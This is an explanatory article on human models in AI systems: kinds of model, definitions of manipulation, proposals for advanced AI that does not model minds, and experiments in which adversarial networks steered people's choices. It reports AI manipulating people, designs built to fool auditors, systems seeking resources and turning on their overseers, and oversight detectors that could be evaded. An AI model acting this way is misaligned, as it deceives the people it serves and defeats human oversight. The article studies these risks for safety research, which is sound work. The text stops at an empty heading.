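# Psychological, physical and aggregate models of humans in AI systems

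## The kinds of human model and the questions asked of them

A human model is any part of an AI system that contains information about people and that the system uses to predict them or to choose actions that affect them. For example, a navigation app holds counts of the cars on each road, and a chatbot's parameters hold a good deal of information about what people find convincing. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term more narrowly, for models of what people value or approve of and for systems that imitate human thinking or behaviour. The wider definition also covers models of bodies and crowds, which matters because some researchers have proposed building advanced AI that models those but not minds.

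A psychological model represents mental states such as beliefs, intentions, preferences or emotions. A tutoring program has one if it keeps an estimate of whether a pupil thinks that 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4. Psychologists call the corresponding human ability theory of mind, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines as the capability to recognise, represent and make inferences about other people's desires, beliefs and intentions. A psychological model leaves out the physical mechanisms behind behaviour. According to *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), its value depends on how much it helps with prediction and planning, not on how closely it matches what goes on in the brain.

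A physical model represents the body's position, movement and strength, the force it can bear before injury, and what it senses. A car's automatic emergency brake uses one to estimate where a pedestrian will be in one second.

A behaviour model predicts what people will do from records of what they have done, without referring to mental states. An online shop, for example, can use a few thousand earlier receipts to predict that a customer who has just bought a tent may buy a camping stove, and it needs no theory of why people camp.

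An aggregate model represents a population by totals, rates or averages. For example, a power company's forecast that a city will draw 900 megawatts at six in the evening doesn't specify how much any one household will use.

### Content and grain

The terms "psychological", "physical" and "aggregate" mark two distinctions, although they are usually presented as three alternatives. The first two describe what a model represents, and "aggregate" describes how finely it does so. A survey of voters' beliefs is both aggregate and psychological. For example, a campaign that learns that 38% of a district expects the local hospital to close has a model of voters' beliefs without modeling any individual voter, and can use it to write a leaflet.

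| What the model represents | One person | A population |
|---|---|---|
| Mental states | A tutoring program's estimate of a pupil's mistaken belief | A survey of voters' beliefs |
| Observed behaviour | A shop's prediction of a customer's next purchase | A forecast of a city's electricity demand |
| The body | A car's estimate of a pedestrian's position in one second | An estimate of how many people in a city have influenza |

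A real system can occupy several cells of the table at once. Engineers can also use models from different cells for the same job, such as predicting where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts the available methods by how they represent motion. Physics-based methods apply equations of motion to the walker's current position and speed. Pattern-based methods learn from recorded paths which way people tend to go. Planning-based methods estimate the walker's destination and compute a route to it. In the table, these are respectively physical, behaviour and psychological models of the same person. Rudenko and colleagues also criticised earlier surveys for arranging the field along a single dimension, which conflated how a method models motion with how much of the surroundings it takes into account. The three-way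 contrast of human models has a similar fault.

The gap between a behaviour model and a psychological one can look thin, so it is worth seeing in detail. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), simulated a robot car that comes up behind two trucks and does best if it merges in front of a human driver in the next lane, which works only if the driver makes room. One version of the car used a neural network that took in the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan and put out the driver's next moves. Another version assumed that the driver acts to maximise a reward

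r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + …

Each φ in the formula measures something a driver might care about, such as distance from the other car, progress along the road or closeness to the edge of the lane. Each θ is a weight for how much the driver cares about one of these things, and the car estimates it from recorded driving. The weights represent preferences, so this is a psychological model, though a very simple one.

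In the comparison by Swamy and colleagues, the car with the psychological model learned from the least data. The model also transferred better to new situations, but its predictions were not reliably more accurate. The comparison favored this car because the simulated human chose its moves by exactly the rule the car assumed. When Swamy and colleagues broke that assumption, the car still drove usefully, though partly because its wrong predictions happened to suit its short planning horizon.

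### Closing a bridge

An invented case shows what each kind of model is good for. A city has to close a bridge for repairs and has an AI system schedule the closure. On a working day 40,000 people cross the bridge, including 3,600 between 5 and 6 p.m. and 60 between 3 and 4 a.m. The next bridge downstream can carry 4,500 people an hour and already carries 2,400 in the afternoon peak.

Aggregate counts are enough to predict the queue. If the city closes its bridge during the day, 6,000 people reach another crossing that can take 4,500, so 1,500 are still waiting at six o'clock, and the last of them waits another 20 minutes. The same arithmetic predicts that ambulances will be late. To predict how the delay affects a patient, the system needs a physical model that includes the fact that a brain survives only minutes after the heart stops.

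Based on counts alone, the small hours also look like the best time to remove a section of the deck, because it would affect only 60 people an hour. A physical model would show that a person who walks off an unlit edge falls into cold water and soon loses the strength to swim. Without such a model, a system would record that person only as an inconvenienced traveller and would have no basis for requesting lights, a barrier and a rescue boat.

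Suppose one in twenty drivers, or 2,000 people, set out believing that the bridge is open. A behaviour model can predict this number if the city has closed bridges before and recorded how many cars turned up anyway. It goes wrong when the closure differs from earlier ones only in what people believe about it. For example, if the city has already announced and postponed this closure twice, many residents will disbelieve the third notice. A model that represents belief can then predict that far more than 2,000 cars will reach the barrier, even though the records contain no comparable case.

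Predicting a panic also takes more than one kind of model. If crossing takes five minutes, about 300 people are on the bridge at any moment in the peak hour. A text message that reads "cracks found, bridge closing now" may make them run. Predicting that they will run takes some model of fear, and predicting where the crush will form takes a model of bodies in a narrow space.

Each of these models also gives the system a way to exploit a badly chosen measure of success. Suppose the city measures success by how few complaints it receives. The system can use aggregate data to find the district that complains least per hour of delay, then send all 1,500 waiting people through its streets. If records of behaviour show that residents rarely reply to notices they get late on a Friday, the system can send notices then. It can use a physical model to route the footpath diversion over 60 steps, which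 keeps frail people and wheelchair users away from the crossing where staff collect complaints. The psychological model gives the system the most options. It can frighten people into staying at home, blame a contractor they already dislike, or tell each resident whatever that person is most likely to believe.

### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Only some of this is manipulation, which at its core is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement rather than by giving them reasons. A notice that states the dates of the closure and warns of a 20-minute queue gives reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this rational persuasion, which they say succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. A fence across the road is coercion, because it removes the option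 whatever the driver thinks. Its designer needs to know how high people can climb, but not their opinions. Akbulut and colleagues also treat nudging as separate, because a nudge rearranges the choice. For example, a navigation app might show the longer route by default while leaving the other route open. They treat deception, such as a false message that the bridge is about to fall, as a special case of manipulation.

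Beyond that core the definitions diverge. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that the competing definitions depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose the scheduling system has learned by trial and error to send alarming notices. It had an incentive to send them because its score improved whenever residents kept quiet. Intent is harder to establish, since nobody at the city wanted frightened residents and it is unclear what it would mean for software to want them. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a system manipulates when it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly, even if no designer intended this. The notices are also covert, because residents can read the words but cannot see why the system chose them. The definition does not include harm, and a resident who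 is frightened into staying at home may even benefit by missing the queue.

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering toward an objective that is also hidden from the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only that the person lack full awareness or understanding of the influence. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reports an objection that applies to both definitions, which is that clear cases of manipulation are often not hidden. The objection seems right, since a cancellation page whose exit button reads "No, I don't care about my family's safety" conceals nothing and still works on the user's guilt instead of their judgement.

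Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it subverts a person's capacity to deliberate. Whether the outcome is also harmful depends on whether the attempt worked and whether the new belief or action hurts the person. The European Union's AI Act bases its prohibition on the outcome, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of an AI model's manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds or behavior. Assessing a system by its tactics could therefore give a different result from assessing it by how many minds it changed.

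The grain of the model matters here too. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that steering a user away from a considered personal choice may benefit the population and still be paternalistic toward that user. If the bridge system talks one driver in ten out of a trip they had good reason to make, the average delay falls, and a model that holds only averages would record an improvement.

### Models that nobody built

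In the bridge case, the city's engineers could list the human models they had put in, but often no such list exists. An implicit model is a human model that a system acquired from its data or its task without anyone building it on purpose. Kumar and Garrabrant gave the example of designing mass transit, a task that is hard even to specify without modelling people because the passengers are human. They added that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who set them.

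Chatbots are the best-studied case. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, on an open chatbot from Meta. The probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same attributes with 92 to 98% accuracy from short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations, without a language model. The conversations were synthetic and written so that their wording revealed the attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot show that the chatbot has a user model or, as Garg says, that it has none. Changing the chatbot's internal activity is a better test. The chatbot had been suggesting direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but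 when Chen and colleagues shifted this activity toward low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights existed. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, made similar edits to three open language models. In one of them, the edits flipped the model's answers about the user in 78% of trials, against 13% for random changes of the same size, and an edit to the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused an identically worded harmful request. The edits also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

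### Three questions

Kumar and Garrabrant held that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to deceive or manipulate them, and few would dispute this. The late-Friday notices suggest that records of behaviour may sometimes be enough to manipulate people without such a model.

Another question is which kinds of human model a system needs to predict harm. If a designer removes a model to prevent manipulation, the system may miss any harms that the model would have helped it predict. How serious this is depends on the work the system does.

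Research on pedestrians and traffic gives some reason to doubt that the kinds of human model can be separated cleanly. One common technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from recorded movements what reward a person seems to be pursuing. Rudenko and colleagues class methods of this type as planning, alongside other models of intention. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a later survey that divides the field into physics-based and learned methods, classes the technique as learning, in the same broad group as networks that only extrapolate from past tracks. An engineer told to build a car without a psychological model would reach different conclusions about whether the technique is allowed, depending on which survey they followed.

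## Proposals to build advanced AI that does not model minds

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar limit for systems far more capable than a car. They want an AI that can do powerful work in science and engineering while knowing too little about people to manipulate them. The proposals differ in what the system must not know and in how anyone would check that it doesn't know it.

### The behaviorist genie

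Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called his proposal a "behaviorist genie". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. According to *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online collection of explanations of AI alignment, this genie would understand material objects and technology extremely well but would model minds only through an approved class of models. The restriction covers human minds, other AIs and, to a degree, the genie itself. One reason for it is that a system with a good model of its programmers could manipulate them. Another is "mindcrime", the worry that a detailed enough simulation of a person would itself be conscious and could suffer.

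Arbital describes two ways to build an advanced AI that does not model minds. Engineers could design a system, possibly a self-modifying one, that detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and switches to an approved model. Or they could build a system from algorithms they fully know, rule out self-improvement, and shape its abilities so that it never becomes very good at modelling people. In the second design, human monitors might approve each new subject before the system starts on it. But if the system tried to start a new subject that involved modelling humans every second, the monitors would have to check 86,400 requests a day by hand.

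The self-modifying design needs a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test must work without loopholes on every hypothesis the system might consider and every program it might run, yet pass enough harmless computations for the system to function. The approved models of humans must be too simple to be conscious. As an exception, the system might be allowed a richer model of some of its programmers' intentions, but not one good enough for manipulating them.

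Above all, the genie must reliably detect whenever it is modelling a human, and Arbital extends this to modelling anything that humans partly affect. For example, a river gauge below a hydroelectric dam may rise every weekday at six because the operators release water when households start cooking. A system that learns to predict the gauge has learned something about when people eat. A detector that flagged every such case would interrupt most engineering work, but ignoring them all would leave implicit models of humans undetected.

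Arbital concedes that the restriction would rule out several obvious ways to learn what people value, and that most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain. A commenter on the page doubted that the restriction would help at all. The commenter argued that if engineers had more or less solved how to control an AI and it still became dangerous once it started thinking about people, it had a deep flaw that would cause trouble in some other way.

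### The independent audit

In arguing for avoiding human models, Kumar and Garrabrant assume that developers are not sure their system is safe but are confident enough to try it. They distinguish what people want on reflection from procedures for finding that out, such as asking people whether they approve. They use "human models" to mean models of these procedures. A typical one is a network that predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome.

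In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human breadth of ability, designs mass transit for a new city. The developers run it in an isolated test environment on made-up data for an ordinary city and then on data for some outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the developers should build one of these designs depends on whether the system models people. If it models only trains and travel times, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also models what evaluators approve of, it may have chosen the design partly because it would please them.

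Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose one design in five is good, and the auditors pass 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. The chance that a design is good, given that it passed, is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If the system knows what the auditors look for, and its bad designs therefore pass 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 22%, even though the auditors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a test for which the pupils have studied past papers instead of the subject. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement (how much knowing one tells you about the other), which makes the audit less independent.

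Some of the problem remains even without human models. When auditors reject a design, the developers debug the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may arrive at a version that passes because it fools the auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, since it acts only once per round of debugging, while a system with a human model can use that model to assess every design it considers. Developers who use human models can regain some independence by fitting many different models of what residents want, letting the system design with half of them and auditing the result with the rest. This works only to the extent that the two halves make different mistakes.

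Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that a small implementation error could turn human modelling into manipulation, because modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Something similar happened when OpenAI was fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 for human approval and a bug flipped the sign of the reward. Human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the team slept, the model learned to write only such text, in fluent language. If the reward had measured only whether a proof was valid, the same bug would have produced invalid proofs.

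"Very close" is too strong, though, as a claim about human models in general. A police analyst might fit a simple statistical formula to a crime database to predict which cases detectives will solve. The formula would contain information that could help someone plan the perfect crime, but it couldn't plan one itself, because that also requires a search over possible actions and a goal that the crime would serve. An AGI might well have both, so the claim is more plausible for the systems Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

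They concede several difficulties. It is hard to specify a transit system without modelling its passengers, and explicit specifications in general tend to leave out things people care about. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at many jobs. A machine that proves theorems or builds things atom by atom doesn't obviously lead to a better future, since somebody still has to decide what to do with it. They advise modelling people very well or not at all, and choosing early.

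### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a training plan that follows from this, called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a network is computing, to make sure that the model reasons about nothing outside these problems. Such a model should be much less able to trick its developers than one with complex models of human behaviour.

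The sandbox isn't sufficient, because a model that works only on permitted problems could still create other models that work on forbidden ones. Hubinger therefore wants developers either to prevent the model from running its own optimisation process or to ensure that any such process is myopic, meaning that it optimises only for the immediate task. He hopes this is easier if the network doesn't model humans, since modelling an agent such as a person may make it more agent-like.

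Hubinger expects that protein folding and nanotechnology alone could bring huge economic benefits and perhaps cures for major illnesses. But STEM AI would not help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. It could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. Hubinger suggests that whole-brain emulation, which reproduces a brain's workings in a computer, might help, though he calls this quite unclear. Emulation would also be an odd product for a system that must not model minds, because an emulation starts as a physical model of neurons but, if it works, becomes the most complete psychological model of a person that anyone has built.

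### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In 2021 Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, discussed human models in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. His main argument had changed since his 2019 post with Kumar. He now said that modelling and manipulation are close in the sense that matters because an overseer would find it hard to tell them apart by looking inside the system. He thought that with 20 years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a network reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a network that reasons about people legitimately from one that is trying to manipulate them.

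For example, the system that schedules the bridge closure would use the fact that residents ignore late-Friday notices whether it was sending the notice on Tuesday so that they read it or on Friday so that they miss it. An overseer who finds this fact in the system therefore learns little about which plan it serves. But if the system's only job is to design the steelwork, any computation about residents is a reason to stop it.

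Garrabrant suggested mutual information between the network and people as a rough idea of what overseers would look for. He compared this to checking a credit-scoring network, where engineers test whether they can recover an applicant's race from the last layer and train the network until they can't. He added that mutual information was not the right measure and that nobody had yet invented the concept he needed.

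Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, although he was more optimistic about oversight. He disagreed about where the modelling comes from, arguing that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A physics system needs to know little about people, even if people train it, while a system for sales and marketing needs to know a lot.

They applied this to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method in which people break hard questions into easier ones and a model learns to reproduce the result. Garrabrant objected that these people also supervise how the model reasons, which carries information about them even when the task is physics. For example, a grader who checks only whether a predicted orbit is correct passes on facts about the orbit, while one who also marks each step as clear or suspicious passes on what that grader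 finds clear. Shah came to agree. He guessed, using numbers he said he had made up, that feedback on the reasoning process might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold and in a marketing system by 1%.

Without this feedback, the system has to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and its methods may be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant tentatively thought this might still be the smaller risk for scientific work. He argued that the two risks are different enough to justify research on both.

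Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI only somewhat smarter than people would be safe, because a system has to predict people to betray them successfully. His strongest objection was that a far more capable system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn on them. Garrabrant answered that he wanted to rely on such systems only for long enough to reach something safer. Even as a temporary measure, the restriction needs to be paired with some other way to tell when the system is getting too capable.

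A listener pointed out that a system might attack whoever runs its sandbox by reasoning about agents, without knowing that they are human. Shah and Garrabrant both thought that a designer who tries to keep a system from modeling humans should keep it from modeling agents in general. Garrabrant worried that any very powerful system has to reason about agents, in which case many plans would fail together.

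Neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected an AI without human models to work out. Shah thought IDA was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, if an actual plan is required. Garrabrant saw no plan that was likely to succeed and wanted to keep the options open. Much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about how well people will be able to understand a network's internals.

### Traffic and physiology

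The conversation contrasted physics with people, but models of human bodies and crowds fall between the two. A strict ban on all information about people would leave an AI with little besides fundamental physics, since even the choice of which objects to name reflects human interests. It makes more sense to judge a model by its hazard, asking whether an overseer could tell a harmless use of it from a harmful one.

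A model that computes a dose of anaesthetic from a patient's weight, age and kidney function does not help anyone mislead the patient, so it can be grouped with models of physics when the concern is manipulation. But the same calculation finds both the safe dose and the lethal one, so an overseer worried about injury has the same problem with it that Garrabrant had with models of minds. The model is also hard to classify because it predicts when the patient will lose awareness, which is a mental state.

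A model that contains only totals and represents no beliefs can still be risky if it links the system's own messages to what people do. Suppose a traffic model predicts that 300 drivers will turn off if a sign reads "delays ahead" and 1,500 if it reads "danger ahead". A system that picks the sign with the larger effect will warn of danger whether or not there is any.

This suggests drawing the line instead between human models that take the system's messages as an input and those that don't. That would allow the dose and the counts, and it would exclude some very simple statistics as well as the sophisticated psychology. This line is also blurry, because drivers infer things from a closed lane too.

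The published proposals treat the same two models less consistently.

| Proposal | What it excludes | Counts of traffic | Model of physiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviorist genie | Models of minds beyond an approved class | The genie must detect that people affect the counts, and could then use an approved model | Allowed as matter, with doubtful cases such as the brain |
| Kumar and Garrabrant | Models of preferences, approval and cognition | Allowed, though the task of moving passengers reveals something about what they want | Allowed |
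| STEM AI | Everything outside abstract technical problems | Doubtful, since real traffic is not an abstract problem | Unclear: Hubinger hopes for cures but bases safety on not thinking about humans in any way |

### Lost usefulness and relearned skills

Critics of Kumar and Garrabrant describe the drawback of avoiding human models as a loss of information. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours a system has to choose among. Twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of 1,048,576, but a system that gets only ten of them still has 1,024 candidates left. Since information about what people want is also information about people, on this view the most useful systems will always contain human models, even if nobody designed them to.

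How much an AI is limited by not modeling minds depends on the task. The rules for checking a proof contain very little about what anyone wants, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does valuable work without a model of minds. The limitation matters much more for the bridge closure, because whether a closure is good or bad depends mostly on how it affects people.

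Competition makes the loss of effectiveness harder to accept. The commenter on Arbital thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety, unless one well-coordinated group took over or the whole world coordinated. The owners of a system that can't predict how society will react must also work out the strategy themselves. One listener at the 2021 conversation suggested that whoever invented nuclear weapons in 1800 would have had plenty of strategic options. Others answered that it is hard to see how to use such a weapon without massive collateral damage, and that the problem of making AI safe would remain. If useful systems need some minimum of human modelling, designers who try to reduce the total may also end up with mostly implicit models, which are the hardest to inspect.

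The other main objection is that a general reasoner would rebuild whatever its designers left out. Suppose engineers build an AI from modules and switch off the one for influencing people. The AI still needs a general ability to learn so that it can handle new tasks, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. Influencing people is useful for almost any goal, from earning money to getting more computing time, so this general ability will eventually produce that skill. Keeping all evidence of humans out of the training data would delay this, but such evidence leaks in easily. Engineers might also try to delete knowledge of minds from a model that has already learned from human text, but whether they can is a separate question for experiment.

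The objection is convincing for a system that has goals and can keep learning, but much weaker for a program that answers one kind of question and learns nothing after training. One suggested remedy targets the AI's motivation, using a detector that fires when the AI starts thinking about manipulating people and a mechanism that makes it drop the thought. The detector would have to work every time, and Garrabrant's argument implies that a detector for any thought about people would be easier to build than one for thoughts about manipulation.

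### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal allows AI to model minds but tries to remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). It argues that a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways the paper describes. The proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

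It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Here Y is a possible answer, X the question, D the data and T a theory. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and less if it takes longer to state. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and the chance that a new drug causes serious harm is 90% under one and 2% under the other. The average is 46%, so a rule that blocks anything above 10% will block the drug, even though it is fairly safe under one of the theories.

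Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the argument formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They say that an honest Predictor, their name for the component that estimates probabilities, models other agents' planning and deception and forecasts the effects of its own answers. But they rule out any training signal that depends on those effects. A video site that trains its recommender on viewing time, for example, rewards the recommender for changing what people do. The Predictor, by contrast, would learn only from a fixed set of data, and its developers could not choose between versions of it based on what happened after they released one.

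The training data must be specially prepared so that the Predictor doesn't pick up human goals by imitating human writing. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one layer of a larger safety system, gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The data record that the company made the statement but leave open whether the product is safe. Similarly, a manipulative letter would be evidence about its writer rather than an example to imitate. Bengio and colleagues state what this preparation must achieve but do not yet have a complete algorithm for it.

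Their safety argument is that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do this, they argue, and nothing in training favours those that do. They express this as a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous Predictors make up at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Those values are invented, and the argument that C and R are small depends on assumptions about how networks learn.

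Even if the bound holds, it covers only harm that originates in the Predictor. *AI Safety* describes the design as removing the Predictor's incentive to manipulate people. People could still use its answers to manipulate others. For example, a campaign could ask how likely a certain voter is to stay at home after reading each of 1,000 messages, then send the one with the highest figure. The Predictor's answers would all be honest, but the campaign would have chosen the message only for its effect on the voter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this kind of misuse, including tailored propaganda and models of voters for suppressing opposition. It proposes that the Scientist AI also estimate whether an answer would cause harm and withhold the answer if the risk is too high, with laws and treaties as further protection. To recognise the harm in the campaign's request,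 the system needs the same knowledge of voters that makes its answers useful to the campaign.

Scientist AI also would not provide the alarm that Garrabrant wanted, because its overseers would expect to find models of deception inside it. They would have to establish that it was only using them to predict. To help them, Bengio and colleagues have the system set out its reasoning in statements whose probabilities feed into the answer, but they concede that knowledge it cannot put into words might stay hidden. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger had raised a related doubt about any AI that is supposed to be a pure model of the world. If it can answer "what is the best action for this agent?", it probably has to run some kind of optimisation, and it is an open question whether anyone can separate that optimisation from modelling.

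The 2025 paper also considers a more modest option, limiting an agent's intelligence instead of its goals. Developers would train the agent on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a general model, and restrict its actions to that task. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car, which has to model the people in front of it but does not need to know their political views. The paper warns that several such agents might still collude, and suggests a Scientist AI as an extra check on them.

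## Experiments that steered choices and perception without a model of beliefs

Most of these proposals assume that an AI that knows little about minds will find it hard to manipulate people. In some laboratory experiments, software changed what people chose or how they judged a picture, even though nobody had given it a representation of what they believed or wanted. The tasks were very simple and some of the effects were tiny, but the software needed surprisingly little information about people.

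### Training an adversary on recorded choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built software that steers people in simple computer games. They began by training a network on records of people playing normally. It was a recurrent network, which carries a few numbers forward from each turn to the next as a kind of memory. On every turn it takes in the player's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is on the screen. It then updates its memory and puts out a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the network to minimise

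L = −Σ ln π(a)

Here a is the action the player took, π(a) is the probability the network had given it, and the sum runs over every turn of every player. The formula has no term for why a player chose an action. A turn adds 0.22 to the total if the network gave 80% to the button the player pressed, and 1.61 if it gave that button 20%.

Dezfouli and colleagues then froze this network and used it as a stand-in for people while they trained a second network, the adversary, which selects what the player sees or earns next. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It receives the reward when the stand-in does what the designers want. Training on volunteers would have been impractical because they tried up to a million training steps.

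Finally, the adversary interacted with real people. In two of the three games, the first network updated its memory from each person's actions, and the adversary used that memory to choose its next move. The adversary had no other information about the person's tendencies.

### Two squares, a space bar and a money game

One game came from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). A participant chooses 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right, and a smiley face means that the choice earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary sets whether each square holds a reward. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the session, so it can't steer people by putting more rewards on the target side. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the stand-in on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target side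 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The stand-in had chosen that side 76.4% of the time.

The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people found. Once a player had won several times on the left and settled there, the adversary could put a reward on the right, where it counted toward the required 25 but the player never saw it. Some simulated players tended to return to the target side after an unrewarded click on the other side, so the adversary hid rewards on the other side right after such a click. Every smiley face was truly worth a cent, but the evidence people saw was badly skewed.

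Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the method on simulated players that use Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a value for each option and moves it partway toward each new result. An adversary trained on these players got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but it got the network trained on human data to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got the Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. The tactics therefore depended on the particular way people respond to wins and losses, which the network had learned from the records.

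In a second game, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the trials, and here it received no information about the individual player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the stand-in on 770 people and tested the resulting order on 139, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors. People make more errors on the rare shape late in the session, so the adversary put many of the rare trials near the end. It couldn't put all of them there, because people become alert to the rare shape when they see it repeatedly.

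Two extra mistakes in 350 trials is a small effect, though Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the adversary had very limited means of causing mistakes. The predictor could equally be used to protect people. A factory that can predict when its inspectors will start to miss faults can give them a break before then, without knowing what they are thinking about.

In each of the third game's ten rounds, an "investor" receives 20 units of money and sends any part of them to a "trustee". The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the stand-in on 232 people who had played as investors against a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as the trustee and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The first played 209 people and earned significantly more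 than the random trustee. The second played 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings.

The greedy adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a player invested very little early on, the adversary sent back up to 75% to encourage them. The fair adversary also built up investment early. If a player later sent 10 units, which became 30, the fair adversary typically returned around 30% of that, and both ended the round with about 20.

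In a news release, CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him as calling the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". "Theoretical" seems fair, because the experiments measured only what people did during a short game for very small stakes. They don't show whether a preference for the left square lasted after the game.

### Whether the network models minds

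The stand-in is a behaviour model, but it may also contain an implicit psychological model. Dezfouli and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the tendencies the adversary exploits as "distilled, implicit generalizations" of familiar cognitive biases.

The money game best supports that view. People usually invested more in the round after a generous repayment, so to predict this the network's memory has to record how well the trustee has treated the player. A psychologist would call the corresponding state in the player trust, or an expectation of being repaid. The network's memory was also useful for prediction and planning, which is the standard *Machine Theory of Mind* uses to judge such models.

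Leaving out beliefs is a drawback because a player's beliefs can change without the player doing anything. If the experimenter tells the investor that the trustee is a program that always keeps everything in the last round, a model of beliefs could predict a normal investment in the next-to-last round and none in the last. The network has no input for the announcement. It also doesn't represent what a player expects separately from what a player wants, so it would treat someone who invests little for fear of being cheated the same as someone who just dislikes risk, as long as the two make the same choices.

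The networks were also very small. Their memories held ten numbers for the two-squares task, eight for the space-bar task and three for the money game, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Three numbers could hold an estimate of how trusting a player is, but not a detailed model of the player's mind. One could test whether they hold such an estimate the way Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot's user model, by changing the numbers directly and checking whether the predicted investments shift as they would if the player's trust had changed.

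The case against calling the three numbers a psychological model seems stronger for networks of this size, but a ban on psychological models works badly either way. If the numbers count as one, the ban covers almost any program that learns to predict choices, including an online shop's. If they don't, the ban permits a program that steered 157 people toward an arbitrary square. A ban on human models that take the system's own messages as input would work better here, because the network takes in exactly what the adversary shows the player.

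### A rule built on a hunch

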